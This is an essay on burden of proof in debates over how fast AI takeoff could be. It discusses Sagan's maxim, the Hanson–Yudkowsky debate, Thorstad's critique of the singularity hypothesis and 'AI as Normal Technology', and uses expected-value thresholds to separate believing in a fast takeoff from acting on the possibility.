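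Bertrand Russell wrote in 1952 about a china teapot orbiting the sun between Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to see. Nobody could disprove it, but nobody would have to believe in it either. This is a good answer to someone who offers "you can't prove that takeoff won't be fast" as a reason to expect a fast takeoff. Most of us go further and think there is no such teapot, and we are right to, because teapots are made on Earth and, as far as we know, nobody has launched one towards Mars. If several companies were spending billions of dollars a year on launching teapots, we should be less sure. People who compare fast takeoff to the teapot therefore need to show that we have equally little reason to expect it.

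The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Thorstad, who uses it against the idea of an intelligence explosion, defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability (its probability before considering the evidence). The maxim then follows from the arithmetic of odds. To raise a claim's probability from 1% to 50%, the evidence has to be 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Several modest pieces of evidence can be enough, since three independent observations that each favour the claim by five to one together favour it by 125 to one.

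The maxim gives us no way to tell which claims are extraordinary. Calling fast takeoff extraordinary is an assertion about where we should start, and it needs reasons. Doctors made a serious mistake of this kind when they took "no acid, no ulcer" for granted and dismissed researchers who thought that bacteria caused stomach ulcers. According to a course on FutureLearn, a 1988 trial clearly demonstrated the role of bacteria, but the US National Institutes of Health did not accept antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. The course quotes a description of the mistake as "placing too heavy a burden on the bacterial theory". Many people who challenge a medical consensus are wrong, though, and this case is famous because the challengers were right.

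### Hanson and Yudkowsky on what is normal

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Much of their disagreement was about what to compare takeoff with.

Hanson argued from economic history. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming, then about 67 times faster with industry. If machine intelligence caused another jump of that size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. But many groups had shared in the earlier transitions, so Hanson expected many to share in this one, without any single project getting far ahead of the rest of the world.

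Yudkowsky reasoned from the mechanism of self-improvement. Farming and industry changed what people did, but the brains that did the inventing stayed much the same. An AI that redesigned itself would change the mind doing the inventing. He thought this made economic history a poor guide to AI takeoff, and that one project could pull far ahead of everyone else in weeks or even hours.

Hanson's best reply was that inventing a theory about what drives progress is easy, so we should prefer theories that people have already tested on many other cases. Yudkowsky's best reply was that nobody had a rule for choosing what to compare AI with. We could compare it with farming and industry, the evolution of human intelligence, or ordinary new products, and each comparison leads to a different forecast.

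I think both replies succeed, or rather, each man was right about the weakness in the other's case.

Two earlier jumps are a tiny sample, and a mechanism nobody has observed may not work as expected. So both men owed an argument for their starting points, and neither could avoid giving one by calling the other's forecast extraordinary.

What seems ordinary also depends on how much history we consider. By the standards of the last century, growth of a few per cent a year is normal and an economy that doubles in months is absurd. But growth has sped up enormously over the whole of human history, and another jump would fit that pattern. Accelerating trends can also stop. Thorstad cites a 1960 model which implied that, if the trend continued, the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

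Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, accepts Sagan's maxim but argues that transformative AI within a few decades is a less extraordinary claim than it sounds. By transformative AI he means AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. His claim is about when such AI will arrive, so someone could agree with him and still want much stronger evidence for a takeoff that lasts weeks.

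Debaters can find out who argued better without agreeing on a starting point. Walton describes a Canadian television programme, *The Great Debate*, that polled its audience before and after each debate and named whoever had gained support the winner. Someone arguing for fast takeoff who raised support from 10% to 25% would win, even though three-quarters of the audience would still disagree.

### Thorstad's challenge and the replies to it

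Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks its defenders carry a heavy burden of proof because it requires intelligence to grow so fast. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

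Besides citing Sagan's maxim, he argues that a single bottleneck can slow a whole process, that growth runs into physical limits, that huge increases in computing power have brought much smaller gains in performance, and that ideas get harder to find. For example, US regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Because he has given reasons, defenders of the hypothesis now owe an answer.

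Thorstad finds Bostrom's answers insufficient. For example, Bostrom suggests that developers could quickly improve an AI by having it absorb the Library of Congress. Thorstad agrees that more data helps, but sees no reason to think it would suddenly produce superintelligence. He points out that humanity already has the library, and that it has improved our abilities only to a limited extent.

He concludes that people should give the hypothesis a low probability until its defenders meet their burden, which is reasonable if his arguments are sound. But he also writes that its falsity "should be uncontroversial", and he can't establish this just by showing that Chalmers and Bostrom argued badly. His own reasons for doubt would have to show that growth will slow before AI far surpasses us, but they mostly show only that it will slow at some point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) agrees with him that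 sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption and that growth in nature usually levels off, but adds that nobody knows when this will happen to automated AI research. Growth that levels off after a tenfold improvement can look the same at first as growth that levels off after a millionfold one.

The best reply to Thorstad is that the danger doesn't depend on such extreme growth. *Rebooting the singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson 2025) argues that a weak version of the singularity hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one but nearly as worrying for AI safety. The abstract for a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, similarly calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but says it is credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities in ways that matter for safety. Defenders may argue for only the weak version, which leaves them less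 to prove, as long as they also give up the conclusions that only the strong version supports.

A discussion under Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's announcement shows how the duty to give the next argument passes from one side to the other. A commenter objected to their assumption that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective computing power, arguing that identical copies of an AI don't bring the new ideas and training that a new colleague would. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of Ava, a hypothetical talented researcher, could retrain and come up with new ideas, whereas a company that kept hiring would have to take less and less able people. The commenter accepted this for a few copies, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots. Kirk-Giannini then owed a reason to think that large numbers of copies would keep helping. Naam reviewed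 experiments that support the commenter's view, in which extra agents helped less and less with hard problems.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor present "AI is normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They say in a note to readers that the essay has "the unusual goal of stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition" and doesn't answer counterarguments point by point.

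Setting out a whole worldview can be useful because it shows readers how the parts fit together, but its predictions still have to be defended, even if the forecast is called "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor do offer reasons, and their opponents have to answer them. For example, Narayanan argues that people can hand work to AI only once they understand the work well enough to specify it.

Some critics have tried to answer *AI as Normal Technology*. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of its theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits on how fast AI can progress. *ai is not normal technology* objects that gradual effects so far don't show that AI is like past technologies. Effects can start gradually and then speed up, as in an epidemic that begins with a few cases.

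Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that they also have a causal explanation: people and organisations are slow to change how they work. This is a strong reason to expect AI to spread slowly through hospitals and law firms, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress inside an AI company, where the people who build the models can start using them immediately.

They also write, in a passage quoted by Jotwell, that because they reject fast takeoff they see no need to imagine a world further ahead, and that people will be better able to prepare for what follows superintelligence if and when it arrives. That advice is sensible if takeoff is gradual, but a fast takeoff may leave no time to prepare, so anyone who follows the advice is relying on the prediction that takeoff won't be fast.

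### Enough to act on, but not enough to believe

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued in 2007 that scholars had been too hasty in applying the legal burden of proof to everyday arguments. A court has to make a decision, so it needs a threshold of proof. In many discussions people only want to become more or less confident, so it may not matter whether their confidence passes a particular level. On this account, how much evidence a claim needs depends on its prior probability and, if someone has to act, on the threshold for acting. With Bayindir, they also presented experimental evidence that probabilities can explain why some arguments from ignorance are reasonable. Macagno and Walton reply that everyday arguments also need an agreed issue, or the burden could shift back and forth endlessly.

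Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would avert a loss of 50 if takeoff is fast, but would achieve nothing otherwise. If the probability of a fast takeoff is p, the precaution is worth taking when

50 × p > 1, which means p > 2%.

A 2% probability of a fast takeoff still means odds of 49 to 1 against, so it doesn't justify believing that one is coming. The table gives the likelihood ratio the evidence must reach for each purpose.

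| Starting probability of a fast takeoff | To justify the precaution (2%) | To make a fast takeoff as likely as not (50%) | To be 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 to 1 | 999 to 1 | 8,991 to 1 |
| 1% | 2 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 891 to 1 |
| 10% | No further evidence | 9 to 1 | 81 to 1 |

Someone who starts at 1% can therefore demand extraordinary evidence before believing in a fast takeoff and still support the precaution on ordinary evidence. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the related point that the risk of a singularity is worth discussing even if its probability is very low.

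The threshold rises if the precaution costs more or might not work. If it would succeed only one time in ten, it is worth taking only above 20%. If it were certain to work but would delay medical advances worth 4, its total cost would be 5 and the threshold would be 10%. According to Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor think new AI safety laws would be premature because they would aim at the wrong targets. This argument is about whether precautions would work, so it could be right even if takeoff is fast.

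People who want a precaution also owe reasons for their estimate of the loss. If they say the loss would be 50 million instead of 50, the probability needed to justify the precaution falls to one in 50 million. If they didn't have to defend that estimate, they could justify almost any precaution by describing a bigger disaster.

Many arguments about takeoff go wrong because one person is talking about belief and the other about action. A sceptic says "there's no good reason to think takeoff will be fast", and someone worried about AI answers "but you can't rule it out". Both might put the probability of a fast takeoff at 5%, but the sceptic thinks he is being asked to believe in it, and the worried person thinks the sceptic is refusing to prepare. They could find out where they disagree by each stating a probability and a threshold for acting. If one says 5% and the other says 0.1%, they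 disagree about how likely a fast takeoff is. If both say 5%, but one would act above 2% and the other only above 20%, they should be discussing the downsides of the precaution and whether it would work.

The side that wants no action often seems to have won the argument when it has only won by default. Macagno and Walton discuss an example from the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, in which one person wants an investor to put money into a property and another opposes it. The investor will keep the money unless convinced, so the opponent wins if nobody says anything, even if the property is a good investment. Similarly, a government that waits to be persuaded before preparing for a fast takeoff has learned nothing about whether one is coming.

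People can also agree on policy while disagreeing about AI. *ai is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of AI but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient, which could be worthwhile whether takeoff is fast or gradual.
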